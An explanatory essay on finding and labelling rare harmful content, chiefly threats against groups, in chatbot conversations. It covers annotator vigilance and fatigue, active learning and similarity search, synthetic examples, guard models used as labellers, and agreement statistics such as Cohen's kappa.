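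Annotators may also miss a second harm in a conversation after finding a first. Radiologists call this kind of error "satisfaction of search" when it involves abnormalities, and Fleck, Samei and Mitroff reported in 2010 a similar effect in other searches for two targets. Becker's displays never contained both letters, so they do not test for this effect. The closest evidence from annotation is that nudity in AI-generated pictures tends to distract annotators from other harms.

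The company could ask annotators "Is there anything more serious here?" whenever they mark a harm. If the question took two seconds on each of 6,000 conversations, it would cost about $67. But annotators would soon learn to click "no" without looking unless some gold items contained two harms.

### Tiredness, distress and shifts

Fatigue is harder to measure than the effect of rarity. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two. Over the seven main batches, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers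 suspect that two students were labelling without much thought.

Agreement had no clear connection with how fast the students worked, but it was lower when they labelled the same tweet at different times. It was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The delay may not have caused the disagreement, because the longest delays came in the later batches, when the students also had assignments and exams.

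For the threat label, gold items are a better test than runs of identical labels, because a careful annotator should answer "no" about 3,300 times between threats. If someone finds most of the planted threats in the morning and half of them in the afternoon, the company can change that person's schedule.

There is little evidence for the common claim that annotators tire after about an hour. In the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, Henley and Piorkowski (2024) mention signs of fatigue after an hour, but they give no measurements of it. Their study compared two labelling screens, and each of its ten participants labelled for only 50 minutes in total. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratory tasks may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because the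 work matters to them.

A paid five-minute break every hour would reduce the number of conversations annotators read by about 8%, so their recall would have to rise from 60% to about 65% for them to find as many threats. It is unknown whether breaks improve recall that much, but people who read about violence and abuse all day should have them anyway.

Disturbing material may also cause misses, because annotators have a reason to skim text they dread reading. Planted threats make this worse. At six a day, an annotator would read about 66 threats in 11 days instead of the usual one. The company should tell annotators about the planted threats before they start and let them opt out of the worst categories without losing pay. It can also plant fewer threats than would maximise recall.

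Giving annotators shifts devoted to one label could help them keep it in mind, but using these shifts for ordinary traffic would mean paying for every conversation to be read again. They make more sense for rereading conversations already marked as hateful. Those shifts would be distressing but short, and up to about 18% of the conversations would contain threats, close to the 20% in the DiagnosUs experiment. At that rate, annotators would have much less reason to raise their threshold for applying the label.

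## Finding enough examples of a rare category

The company needs examples of threats to plant among its annotators' work and to train and test a classifier. At a prevalence of 0.03%, its annotators would have to read about 333,000 random conversations to collect 100 threats, even if they missed none. That is more than three times the budget. At a recall of 60%, they would have to read about 556,000.

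In 2022 OpenAI did much better than random sampling by using a classifier to select what people labelled, an approach called active learning. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected items, so finding 100 threats would take about 15,000 labels. At 96 seconds per conversation and $20 an hour, that would cost about $8,000, compared with $178,000 for random sampling.

### How OpenAI chose what to label

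Markov and colleagues repeated the following steps:

1. They drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and had the latest version of their classifier score every item.
2. They picked items in three streams. One was random, so that part of the data kept the natural mix. Another consisted of items that scored above a threshold for some category. The last consisted of items with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure.
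3. They pooled the streams and adjusted the mix so that no large group of items with the same metadata crowded out the others. Each group's weight was proportional to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight.
4. Annotators labelled the selected items, and the team retrained the classifier on them.

The researchers compared the method with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 items and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning found 10 times as many examples of sexual content involving minors, 21 times as many of self-harm and 22 times as many of hateful threats. The classifier's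 performance on some rare categories improved by up to ten times.

The figure for threats is the least certain, because it compares about 40 threats with about two. The 17-fold increase for sexual content is more reliable, because it compares roughly 1,500 items with 90.

The company in the running example could not scale this up to find 100 threats. Each batch of 500,000 items contained about 150 threats, and people labelled about 13 of them. At the same ratio, the company would have to score 3.75 million conversations, and it has only one million. It could label a larger share of those, but the additional conversations would be less promising, so a smaller proportion of the labelled conversations would probably be threats.

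### Why the most uncertain items may all be harmless

Choosing the items closest to 0.5 is known as uncertainty sampling. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the classifier's estimated probability that the label applies, and the result is highest at p = 0.5. The reasoning is that a classifier improves little from training on an item it already classifies with high confidence.

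Uncertainty sampling works well when categories are fairly common. But a classifier can't be uncertain about a category it has never seen, as Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*. Suppose its training data contain insults but no veiled threats. It may score a veiled threat about Friday's service at the mosque near zero, and hundreds of rants about football referees near 0.5. Annotators then receive the rants. Labeling them improves the classifier's scores for rants, but the budget can run out before anyone labels a threat.

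Uncertainty sampling, which selects the items the classifier is least sure about, may miss real threats even when the classifier has been trained on a few known ones. If the classifier scores angry language too highly, real threats might all score above 0.9, while everything near 0.5 is harmless. Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *GALAXY*, proved that in the worst case uncertainty sampling selects no rare items. OpenAI also selected high-scoring items for labeling, which gave some protection against this problem, but the classifier still needed examples of the rare category to give those items high scores.

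### Letting people search

People can also look for the first examples themselves. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) studied this for AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid web pages with content such as hate speech. Between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages had such content, depending on the category. The paper compared active learning, in which people label examples that a model picks, with "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each category.

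Attenberg and Provost used six collections of text in which the rare category made up between about one in 20 and one in 200 items. When the category was very rare, searching improved the classifier much faster than active learning did. They concluded that the main difficulty was finding any rare examples, rather than especially informative ones.

However, the researchers only simulated searching in these experiments, by drawing at random from examples that already had labels, half from the rare category and half from the rest. A real searcher sometimes fails, and will find "I will kill you all" more easily than a veiled threat. At AdSafe itself, the researchers found that combining searching with active learning worked better than either alone.

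Annotators who read random conversations need about 89 hours to find one threat. At OpenAI's yield of 0.67%, they need about four hours. If they can find a new threat with a search engine in less than four hours, searching is a better use of their time.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) explains mathematically why one example can save so much work. Suppose every item is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the harmful items occupy a single stretch 0.0003 long. A program that can only request labels for individual points may need more than 3,000 labels to find a harmful one. If someone gives it one harmful point, it can find each end of the stretch by repeatedly requesting the label of the midpoint between a harmful point and a harmless one. Fewer than 40 labels are enough to locate both ends to within a hundredth of the stretch's length. With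 the example, the number of labels needed for an acceptable error rate of ε is proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

If the harmful examples fall into several separate groups, someone has to find an example from each. Threats are probably like this, with open death threats in one group and veiled warnings in another.

A keyword list is an obvious way to start a search but a poor substitute for a classifier. Research cited in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) found that people tend to leave out many relevant words, and that two people's lists often have little in common. Wankmüller tested keyword lists on three tasks, including finding posts that were offensive to disabled people. Classifiers trained through active learning on 1,000 labelled documents beat the lists by 0.19 to 0.48 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where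 1 is perfect. Automatically adding related words to the lists usually made the results worse.

A keyword search can still provide the first few cases. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert who labelled 200 product reviews, ten at a time. Starting with a text search helped the classifier when the category was rare and did not harm its later performance. But the search initially made the classifier look better than it was, while uncertainty sampling made it look worse. A company must therefore correct any estimate it makes from an enriched sample, one chosen to contain more rare cases than ordinary traffic.

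### Looking for cases like the ones already found

Once the company has a threat, software can look for similar messages. A language model can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Hartford and colleagues used embeddings to find rare meanings of words, such as "bass" meaning a fish in discussions that are mostly about music. They took an example sentence for each meaning from a dictionary, and chose sentences for labelling with a probability proportional to:

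exp(−d ÷ λ)

Here d is the distance between a sentence and the example, and λ determines how far the search spreads. Once annotators found a case of a meaning, the program stopped searching for that meaning and used uncertainty sampling to find more cases.

The researchers tested the method on 21 words from Reddit. When the common meaning was 200 times as frequent as the rare one, classifiers trained on 100 labels chosen this way were 11% more accurate than with random selection and 5% more accurate than with ordinary active learning. The method helped with two-thirds of the words and made no difference to the rest. The gains were smaller for still rarer meanings, which were hard to find even with an example.

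*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) describes SEALS, a related method for very large collections. SEALS starts with five known positives and 95 random negatives and finds the nearest neighbours of each item, usually 100 per item. A simple classifier scores only these neighbours, people label the 100 best candidates, and SEALS adds the neighbours of those candidates to the pool to be scored. In the main experiments, this cycle repeated until people had labelled 2,000 items.

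The candidates for labelling can be the items with the least certain predictions or those the classifier scores as most likely to be positive. The second choice suits active search, which aims to find as many positive cases as possible rather than to train the best classifier. In a collection of 640,000 photographs where each concept appeared in 0.11% to 0.20% of the images, active search with SEALS found 74% of the positive images, with people labelling only 0.31% of the collection. In a collection of 6.8 million images, with concepts as rare as 0.002%, it found 35%.

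SEALS mainly saves computing time. Scoring every image gave almost the same results as SEALS, so a company with one million conversations could score them all. The saving matters more for huge collections. With SEALS, choosing a batch from 10 billion images took seconds on one machine, compared with several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

The method works best when the examples in a category resemble one another. In the larger collection, it found 75% of the pictures of rats, but only 7% of the pictures of people laughing and 2% of those labelled "performing arts".

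Coleman and colleagues got their worst results on text, using 14 million sentences from book reviews, 3.2% of which were spoilers. With 2,000 labels, neither active learning nor active search trained a better classifier than random selection did, and with larger budgets of up to 100,000 labels, both did worse. The same thing happened when the program scored the whole collection, so restricting the search to neighbours was not the cause. The searches found roughly 700 spoilers in 2,000 labels, compared with about 64 expected in a random sample, but these didn't help the classifier recognise others.

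The researchers suggest that what counts as a spoiler depends on the book. "The butler did it" and "she marries the captain" both reveal an ending but have little else in common. The average similarity between the embeddings of two spoilers was 0.004, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. For images of the same concept, the average was 0.45 in one photograph collection and 0.36 in the other.

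Threats against groups may be scattered in a similar way. The nearest neighbours of the message about Friday's service could well be harmless announcements of prayer times. Newer embeddings may be better than the 2019 model used in the spoiler experiment at separating threats from harmless messages on the same subject, but the company should test them on threats from its own data before relying on them.

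### Finding cases and training a classifier

A strategy that finds more rare cases does not always produce a better classifier. In the smaller photograph collection, choosing the items most likely to be positive found 74% of cases and choosing the most uncertain items found 57%, but the two strategies produced almost equally good classifiers. With 10 billion images, choosing the most likely positives produced a poor classifier, probably because many of the images were near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues also found that this strategy collected many rare images but produced less accurate classifiers than their own method, GALAXY.

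GALAXY tries to find uncertain items on both sides of the boundary between categories. It ranks all items by the classifier's score and looks for the place where the true labels change. If people have labelled a high-ranked item as a threat and a lower one as harmless, they next label the item halfway between them, and keep halving the gap until they find the boundary. With 1,000 items in the gap, this takes about ten labels. GALAXY then selects items on both sides of the boundary, wherever it falls on the classifier's scale.

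In eight experiments with images, GALAXY needed up to about 30% fewer labels than the next-best method. For example, it reached 92% accuracy on pictures of house numbers with 1,700 labels, while the next-best method needed 2,500.

GALAXY is less suitable for the company because threats are much rarer than the categories in the experiments. The rarest of those categories made up about 1% of images, so a first batch of 100 random images had a 63% chance of including one. At the prevalence of threats, the chance is only 3%, and without a known threat the program has no gap to halve. Annotators also have to label each batch one item at a time, because each label determines which item comes next. At 96 seconds per conversation, a batch of 100 would take one annotator nearly three hours while the others waited.

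The company should therefore favour likely threats when choosing conversations to plant among annotators' work. It should add uncertain conversations to the training data, including harmless messages that resemble threats.

### Synthetic examples

A language model can also write the missing examples from the label definitions. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3 because they had trouble finding public data on self-harm and extremely graphic violence. They filled in templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and a word it had to contain. One template also banned the phrase "self-harm", so the model had to describe the subject without naming it. When a category remained rare after several rounds of active learning, they gave the model real examples to imitate and had people label what it wrote. They report that this brought a noticeable improvement.

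Another synthetic set helped to correct a bias in an early version of the classifier, which classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. From these pairs, the classifier could learn that neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

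They tested the classifier on real traffic after training it on public data, then with 69,000 curated synthetic examples added, and finally with 60,000 labelled items from real traffic as well. The scores combine precision and recall:

| | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real traffic too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Hateful threats | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
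| Sexual content involving minors | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The synthetic examples helped with threats but made the classifier worse at recognising extremely graphic violence. Examples from real traffic helped more in most of these categories and accounted for nearly all the improvement on self-harm.

Adding unchecked synthetic data made the classifier worse. The researchers generated twice as many examples as they had labelled items and labelled each one according to its prompt, so a text counted as harmful if they had asked for a harmful one. They suspect that errors in these examples degraded a classifier that already had plenty of good data, and they note that studies reporting benefits often started with very little data.

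The company could therefore start with model-generated threats, but people should check each one. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, though they may still produce the kinds of threat that everyone already recognises.

### The risk of finding only familiar cases

Keyword searches, similarity searches and classifiers all tend to miss examples unlike the ones already known. A keyword search finds messages that contain the keyword, a similarity search finds messages like its starting examples, and a classifier gives high scores to what it has learned to recognise. A company using these methods could collect hundreds of open death threats and never find one written in coded language. If it built its test set the same way, that set would also lack coded threats, so the classifier would score well despite missing them.

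Attenberg and Provost saw this in active learning, where a poor classifier kept making the same mistakes, so large parts of the rare category never reached the training data. They also warn that keyword filters skew both training and test data towards particular kinds of case. Similarity search can also miss much of a category. In the collection of 6.8 million photographs, chains of close neighbours connected 94% of the pictures of rats but only 19% of the pictures of people laughing.

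Selecting cases by their wording can also teach a classifier to rely on that wording. Markov and colleagues had 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, and their classifier sometimes treated the phrase itself as hate. If the company collects threats by searching for "mosque", it should also include plenty of harmless messages about mosques.

OpenAI's random stream helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a threat looks like, and each conversation in it could contain any of the 20 harms. But it is a slow way to find rare varieties. Suppose coded threats make up a fifth of all threats, or 0.006% of conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 45% chance of containing one, and the annotator must still recognise it.

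The company should therefore also look for cases outside its own selection. It can read complaints from users, ask the targeted groups what they receive, and follow up news reports of attacks. It can also pay someone to look for threats that the classifier missed. In the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, people search for an example that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong. The company learns more from one such example than from another threat that the classifier would have caught.

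### What the budget can buy

The company might divide its budget as follows, assuming that its classifier achieves half of OpenAI's yield and that a searcher needs four hours to find each threat outside the million conversations:

| Use of the budget | Passes | Threats expected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random conversations | 70,000 | 21 |
| Conversations chosen by the classifier | 20,000 | 67 |
| Searching elsewhere | Time for 10,000 | 67 |
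| Total | 100,000 | 155 |

The total is about five times the 30 threats the company could expect from random reading, and not far short of the 200 it would need for planting. Neither the total nor the 30 includes threats that annotators fail to recognise. The estimate of how common threats are becomes somewhat less precise, because it now rests on 21 threats instead of 30, which raises the random error in the count from about 18% to 22%. If searching takes 20 hours per threat, the figure in the last row falls to 13, and the company should probably move some of that time to the classifier's selection.

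A label with few examples in a random sample may therefore still be workable, and the company shouldn't drop it for that reason alone. Hartford and colleagues' program stops searching for examples of a meaning once there is enough evidence that the meaning falls below a chosen frequency. That rule is sensible for an obsolete sense of "bass", and it would suit requests to forge loyalty cards. But if the company applied it to threats, it would discard a label for being rare, however much harm a missed case could do.

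A better test is to spend a fixed amount of time, perhaps a week, looking for examples by several methods. If people who know the subject still find almost none, the company has more reason to doubt it can train a classifier for the label. OpenAI's random sample contained only about two hateful threats, yet its classifier eventually recognised them better than it recognised harassment, which was about 18 times as common.

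## Dividing the labelling between language models and people

A language model can read far more than people can for the same money. If one reading by a model costs a tenth of a cent, the company in the running example can have a model read all one million conversations for $1,000, while 100,000 readings by people cost about $53,000. A prompt can also list 80 labels as easily as nine, because the list doesn't have to fit on an annotator's screen. This removes much of the conflict between a detailed taxonomy and a limited budget, although long lists cause problems for models too. Several models can also miss the same rare harm, and the company won't find out unless people read some of the conversations that the models labelled safe.

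### Long lists and label order

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Ant Group's AI Security Lab that checks content against whatever rules an operator supplies. Its developers observed that checking one category's rules at a time was more reliable than asking about every category in one prompt, because unrelated rules interfered with the decision. Separate checks take longer, so they changed the model to process the content once and then apply each category's rules separately. This is like having a person read a conversation once and then answer questions about it on several short screens.

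In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) split 15 categories of harm among five small guard models, each covering a group of related harms, with mixed results. The specialist for misconduct by AI agents scored 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a single model of the same size that covered all 15 categories scored 81 on that group. The specialist for physical harm also did better than the single model, 79 to 73, but the one for non-violent misconduct did slightly worse. Across all the categories, the best version of the complete system scored 71.0, and the best single model scored 70.5. The system also needs a router, a model that decides which specialists see a conversation. If the router sends a threat to no specialist, the system treats it as safe.

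The order of the labels in a prompt can change a model's answer as well. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives a formula for choosing one label from a list of K:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the model's raw score for the name of label k, and p_k is the resulting probability. The raw scores depend partly on where each name appears in the prompt, so reordering the names can change which label scores highest. The probabilities also add up to 1, so raising one label's probability lowers the others. For a threat against a mosque, a general label for hateful language could receive a higher probability than the label for threats, even though both apply.

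*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested the effect of label order on scales, such as ratings from low to high. Writing the labels as words instead of numbers improved accuracy by 1.3 points but raised the measure of sensitivity to label order by 59.5 points. Harm categories don't form a scale, so the effect may differ for them. The company can check by giving a model the same gold items with the labels in several orders.

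*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that addresses both problems. The researchers shuffled the labels at every training step, and the model gives each harm label its own probability, so two labels can apply at once.

### Harms that every model misses

The available measurements of how well language models apply rare labels are discouraging. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 Bengali social media posts as hateful, and language models gave an average of 37 of them (80%) a fallback label such as "no" or "other" instead. They did the same with 57% of 84 posts on specialised subjects such as technology and sport. The sample is small, and the result may not carry over to English, but the models missed twice the share of hateful posts that annotators in the running example miss of threats (40%).

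*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in labels for translation errors. Models agreed fairly well with people on common errors, but on many rare ones, such as a wrong currency format, every model scored zero. People also did badly on rare labels. For text left untranslated, agreement between two rounds of human annotation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect, so the labels themselves may be part of the problem. Newer models have overtaken those tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the company should test current models on its own gold threats before assuming that they share this weakness.

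Using several models helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of three models misses 30% of threats independently, all three will miss 2.7%, or about eight of the 300 in the full million. But if a fifth of the threats are in coded language that no model recognises, all three will miss those 60.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they are given the same definitions. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Gemma model confused categories that a Llama model had also confused. The researchers consider this consistent with a shared cause, since both models had the same documents, definitions and prompts. If a threat is badly defined, three models may well misapply the definition in the same way.

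Models can also fail in languages where the company has few people to check them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model trained largely on synthetic prompts, describes a trial in which a model checked whether Amharic translations had kept the harmful intent of the originals. The model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate automatic test found accurate. In another case, a model refused in Swahili instead of translating a prompt, and a filter let the refusal through with a harmless label. The company should record refusals as "not answered" and pass those conversations to a person.

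### How four projects settle disagreements

Mo and colleagues built the GuardZoo collection from 32,460 conversations in nine existing datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each marked every conversation as safe or unsafe and chose categories for the unsafe ones. The researchers accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on both the safety label and the categories, and sent the remaining 12,327 (38%) to professional annotators.

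Under this arrangement, a rare harm can still be caught if only one model marks it, because any disagreement sends the conversation to a person. If all three models label the conversation safe, it enters the collection as safe. Mo and colleagues audited their annotators' work every day but report no human check of the unanimous labels. At 96 seconds each, rereading 1,000 of those conversations would have taken about 27 hours.

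If the company's models disagreed on 38% of a million conversations, it could not send every dispute to people, because 380,000 disputes would be nearly four times its budget. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer disputes, because less of it is unsafe than in GuardZoo, where about half is.

Zaratiana and colleagues started with a public dataset whose safe and unsafe labels they describe as human-made. They gave GPT-4.1 only the unsafe items to sort into 14 harm categories, including "Other", and automatically labelled the safe items "benign". If a person has marked a rare harm as unsafe but GPT-4.1 doesn't recognise it, the item gets the wrong category but stays among the unsafe ones. If a person has wrongly marked the harm as safe, it becomes an example of "benign" and GPT-4.1 never sees it. When Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed their model's apparent mistakes on test sets, they found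 this kind of labelling error in "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which was labelled "safe".

Their experiments also suggest that a model should answer the narrow questions about every item, without a gate. In one version, a prompt counted as unsafe if the model either called it unsafe or assigned it any harm category. Compared with using the safe-or-unsafe question alone, this raised the score from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of plainly harmful prompts, but extra false alarms lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation data. A gate makes sense for people because their time is expensive, but this model answers all the questions in a single reading.

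*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) labelled English prompts and responses with Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, then resolved disagreements with the help of a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the dataset's existing safe or unsafe labels. The larger model favoured recall, so the final labels include more harms. This helps catch a rare harm that only one model marks, but any false alarms go directly into the training data. If both models miss a harm, there is no disagreement to resolve, though an existing "unsafe" label may still reveal the mistake.

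Kumar and colleagues then copied the English labels to translations in 16 other languages, so a threat missed in English could be missed in all 17. They used only GPT-4o to label 430,000 real conversations in various languages. People checked 50 items per language for translation quality and harmfulness, but not for the category of harm. Their agreement on harmfulness was 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

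SingGuard was stricter about agreement. When relabelling public data, it kept an item only if several models gave consistent answers, and it discarded items that failed a final check of the safe or unsafe label. It reports over 90% accuracy on that label in a human-labelled test set. However, models tend to disagree on unusual threats, so the guard model may never train on them.

| | Who settles a disagreement | What happens to a harm that every model misses |
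|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | People | It counts as safe, and no person reads it |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Nobody, because only one model assigns categories | It gets the wrong category, or "benign" if the first label was "safe" |
| Kumar and colleagues | A model that favours recall, with the existing labels | It probably counts as safe, in every language |
| *SingGuard* | Nobody, because the developers discard the item | It counts as safe |

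People may also defer to a model's suggestion. Mo and colleagues gave their annotators each disputed conversation with definitions and examples, but do not say whether the annotators could see the models' votes. Someone who sees two votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe" may side with the majority, which could be wrong about a veiled threat. The company should hide the votes until the annotator has answered. If it wants to show them to save time, it can first test the effect by giving all its annotators the same gold threats, showing half of them a wrong "safe" suggestion, and comparing how many threats each group misses.

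### Why detail is cheaper in synthetic data

Dividing a label into subcategories leaves fewer real conversations for each one. But when a language model writes the examples, it can be told to write more for each subcategory, so a longer list produces more varied data. Singh and colleagues use synthetic data for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write about.

HaloGuard takes this furthest. It defines 46 policies, 17 of them for harmless subjects, and divides them into 2,940 subcategories. It uses these to produce about 1.26 million prompts, or about 430 per subcategory, including translations and reformatted copies. The guard model learns only 75 labels, which are reduced to "safe" or "unsafe" for the final verdict, so nobody has to choose among all 2,940 subcategories.

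They argue that the detail of the list limits what the data can cover. A model told to write about violence will produce a few typical scenes, but naming a particular way of committing arson will produce something more specific. They also varied the form of each prompt, such as whether it asked for a direct request or a role-play, and a brief overview or technical steps.

Narrow subcategories also let developers write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt. The entry for arson lists words such as "accelerant" and legitimate uses of them, such as investigating a fire. Like OpenAI's paired sentences, these pairs keep a guard model from relying on a word alone. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the model rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

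The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averaged 90.9 out of 100 across seven test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. This doesn't show how much the detail contributed, since the rivals also differed in their underlying models and training data. The tests measured only whether the model could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, so the scores are weak evidence about any single rare category.

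The company could apply the method to threats by listing 30 kinds, from open death threats to hints about a date and place, and having the model write an example of each along with a similar but harmless message. The message about Friday's service at the mosque might be paired with an announcement that Friday's service will be the last before a renovation. But the list will not include coded expressions that nobody on the team knows, so the model will never write examples of them.

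### Adding a label by changing the policy

Most guard models must be retrained to recognise a new category, but an operator can add a label to SingGuard by writing a rule. To teach the model to follow the rules, its developers paired the same content with different policies and worked out the correct answer for each pairing. In its slow mode, the model checks one by one whether each rule applies.

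The developers tested this on 2,000 examples, divided equally among four situations. They compared SingGuard's slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that reads text and images:

| Situation | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A new rule forbids content that the usual policy also treats as harmful | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| A new rule forbids content that the usual policy allows | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
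| The usual policy treats the content as harmful, but no current rule forbids it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Neither the usual policy nor any current rule forbids the content | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard enforced a new rule much more often when the content already looked harmful, so it would probably handle an open death threat more reliably than a veiled one. When the content did not look harmful, Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model that reasons before answering, reached 51.8%, so SingGuard's special training may account for only part of its lead. Language models wrote the new rules in this test, and the rules did not specifically concern rare harms.

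Singh and colleagues' guard model averaged 0.85 out of 1 on two tests of how well models follow custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. Asking the guard model to explain its reasoning did not raise its average.

GuardZoo gives reason for more caution about unfamiliar labels. Before any training on its 15 categories, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 got 70% of safe-or-unsafe decisions right but scored only 4 out of 100 for naming the categories. After training, it scored 69 for naming them, but only 29 on data from sources it had not seen. The score of 4 probably reflects both a mismatch between the model's own labels and GuardZoo's and a failure to recognise the harms.

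Even a mediocre guard model can be useful for searching. If the company added a rule about threats and got SingGuard's results from the second and fourth rows, the model would mark 171 of the 300 threats and about 84,000 harmless conversations. At a minute each, people would need 1,400 hours to check them, which would cost $28,000, or about $164 for each threat among them. Random reading costs nearly $1,800 for each threat in the sample. The test paired harmless content with distracting rules, so ordinary conversations might produce fewer false alarms.

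Slow mode takes 7.28 seconds per item, or about 2,000 hours of computing for a million items. A mixed mode averages 0.67 seconds by stopping early when the model is confident in its first answer, and it is nearly as accurate across the four situations. But stopping early adds another gate, so a coded threat that the model confidently labels safe never reaches the rule-by-rule check.

### A division of labour for the running example

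The company can combine the better parts of these arrangements:

1. Three models from different companies read every conversation twice, once for the gravest labels and once for the rest, with the labels in varying order.
2. If any model marks a grave label or refuses to answer, the conversation goes to two people who can't see the models' answers. A threat counts if either person marks it, and a specialist reviews it before anyone acts.
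3. For common and less serious labels, such as adult sexual content, the company accepts unanimous answers and has people check a sample of them.
4. People also read a random sample of the conversations that all three models called safe.

Suppose the models mark every threat except the 60 in coded language, and also mark 1% of harmless conversations. At a tenth of a cent per reading, the models cost $6,000, as much as about 11,000 human passes. The budget might then look like this:

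| Use of the budget | Passes | Threats present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models reading everything twice | Cost of 11,000 | – |
| Two people reading each marked conversation | 20,500 | 240 |
| One person reading each conversation in a random sample of those called safe | 50,000 | 3 |
| Gold items, disputes over other labels and searches for unusual threats | 18,500 | Unknown |
| Total | 100,000 | At least 243 |

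The models help most in the second row. About 2.3% of the conversations there are threats, so the two people see a threat once every 43 conversations instead of once every 3,333. Threats are still rare enough that they will miss many. If each person recognises 60%, together they will find about 200 of the 240, or somewhat fewer if they miss the same ones.

Half the budget goes on a sample of 50,000 conversations that contains about three threats. A sample of 10,000 would have a 55% chance of containing none, and the company might then wrongly conclude that its models miss nothing. Each threat in the sample of 50,000 represents about 20 among all the conversations called safe. If people find none, as many as 60 threats could still remain, or about 100 if the readers recognise only 60% of threats. The check can therefore reveal that the models are missing hundreds of threats, but it can't show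 that they are missing none. The same sample also tests the models on the other 19 labels.

The company could take part of the sample from conversations that a model almost marked. This method, called uncertainty sampling, would probably find more threats, but it tends to miss unfamiliar ones, so the company should still choose most of the sample at random.

If a reader finds a coded threat, the company can add the code to the definition and have one model read the million conversations again for $1,000. That could uncover many of the other 59.

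## Measuring whether a rare label is reliable

The company now has people and models marking threats and needs to know how far it can trust their labels. The usual test is to have two annotators label the same items and measure how often they agree. When a label is rare, they agree on nearly every item, even if the label is unreliable.

Suppose two annotators read the same 10,000 conversations. Both mark the same three as threats, and each marks two more that the other does not. They disagree on four conversations, so their raw agreement is 99.96%. But they agree on only three of the seven conversations that at least one of them marked as a threat.

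*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains that raw agreement is an average of agreement on positives and agreement on negatives, weighted by how often the annotators give each answer. Here "threat" makes up 0.05% of the answers, so agreement on threats has 1/2,000 of the weight.

### Agreement on positives and Cohen's kappa

One remedy is to leave out the conversations that neither annotator marked:

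agreement on positives = 2 × items both marked ÷ (A's marks + B's marks)

In this case the result is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60.

The more common measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts raw agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement annotators would reach if each marked as many conversations as they actually did, but chose them at random. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. Two people who each marked five of 10,000 conversations at random would almost never choose the same one, so they would disagree on about ten. The real annotators disagreed on four, so kappa is 1 − 4/10, or 0.60.

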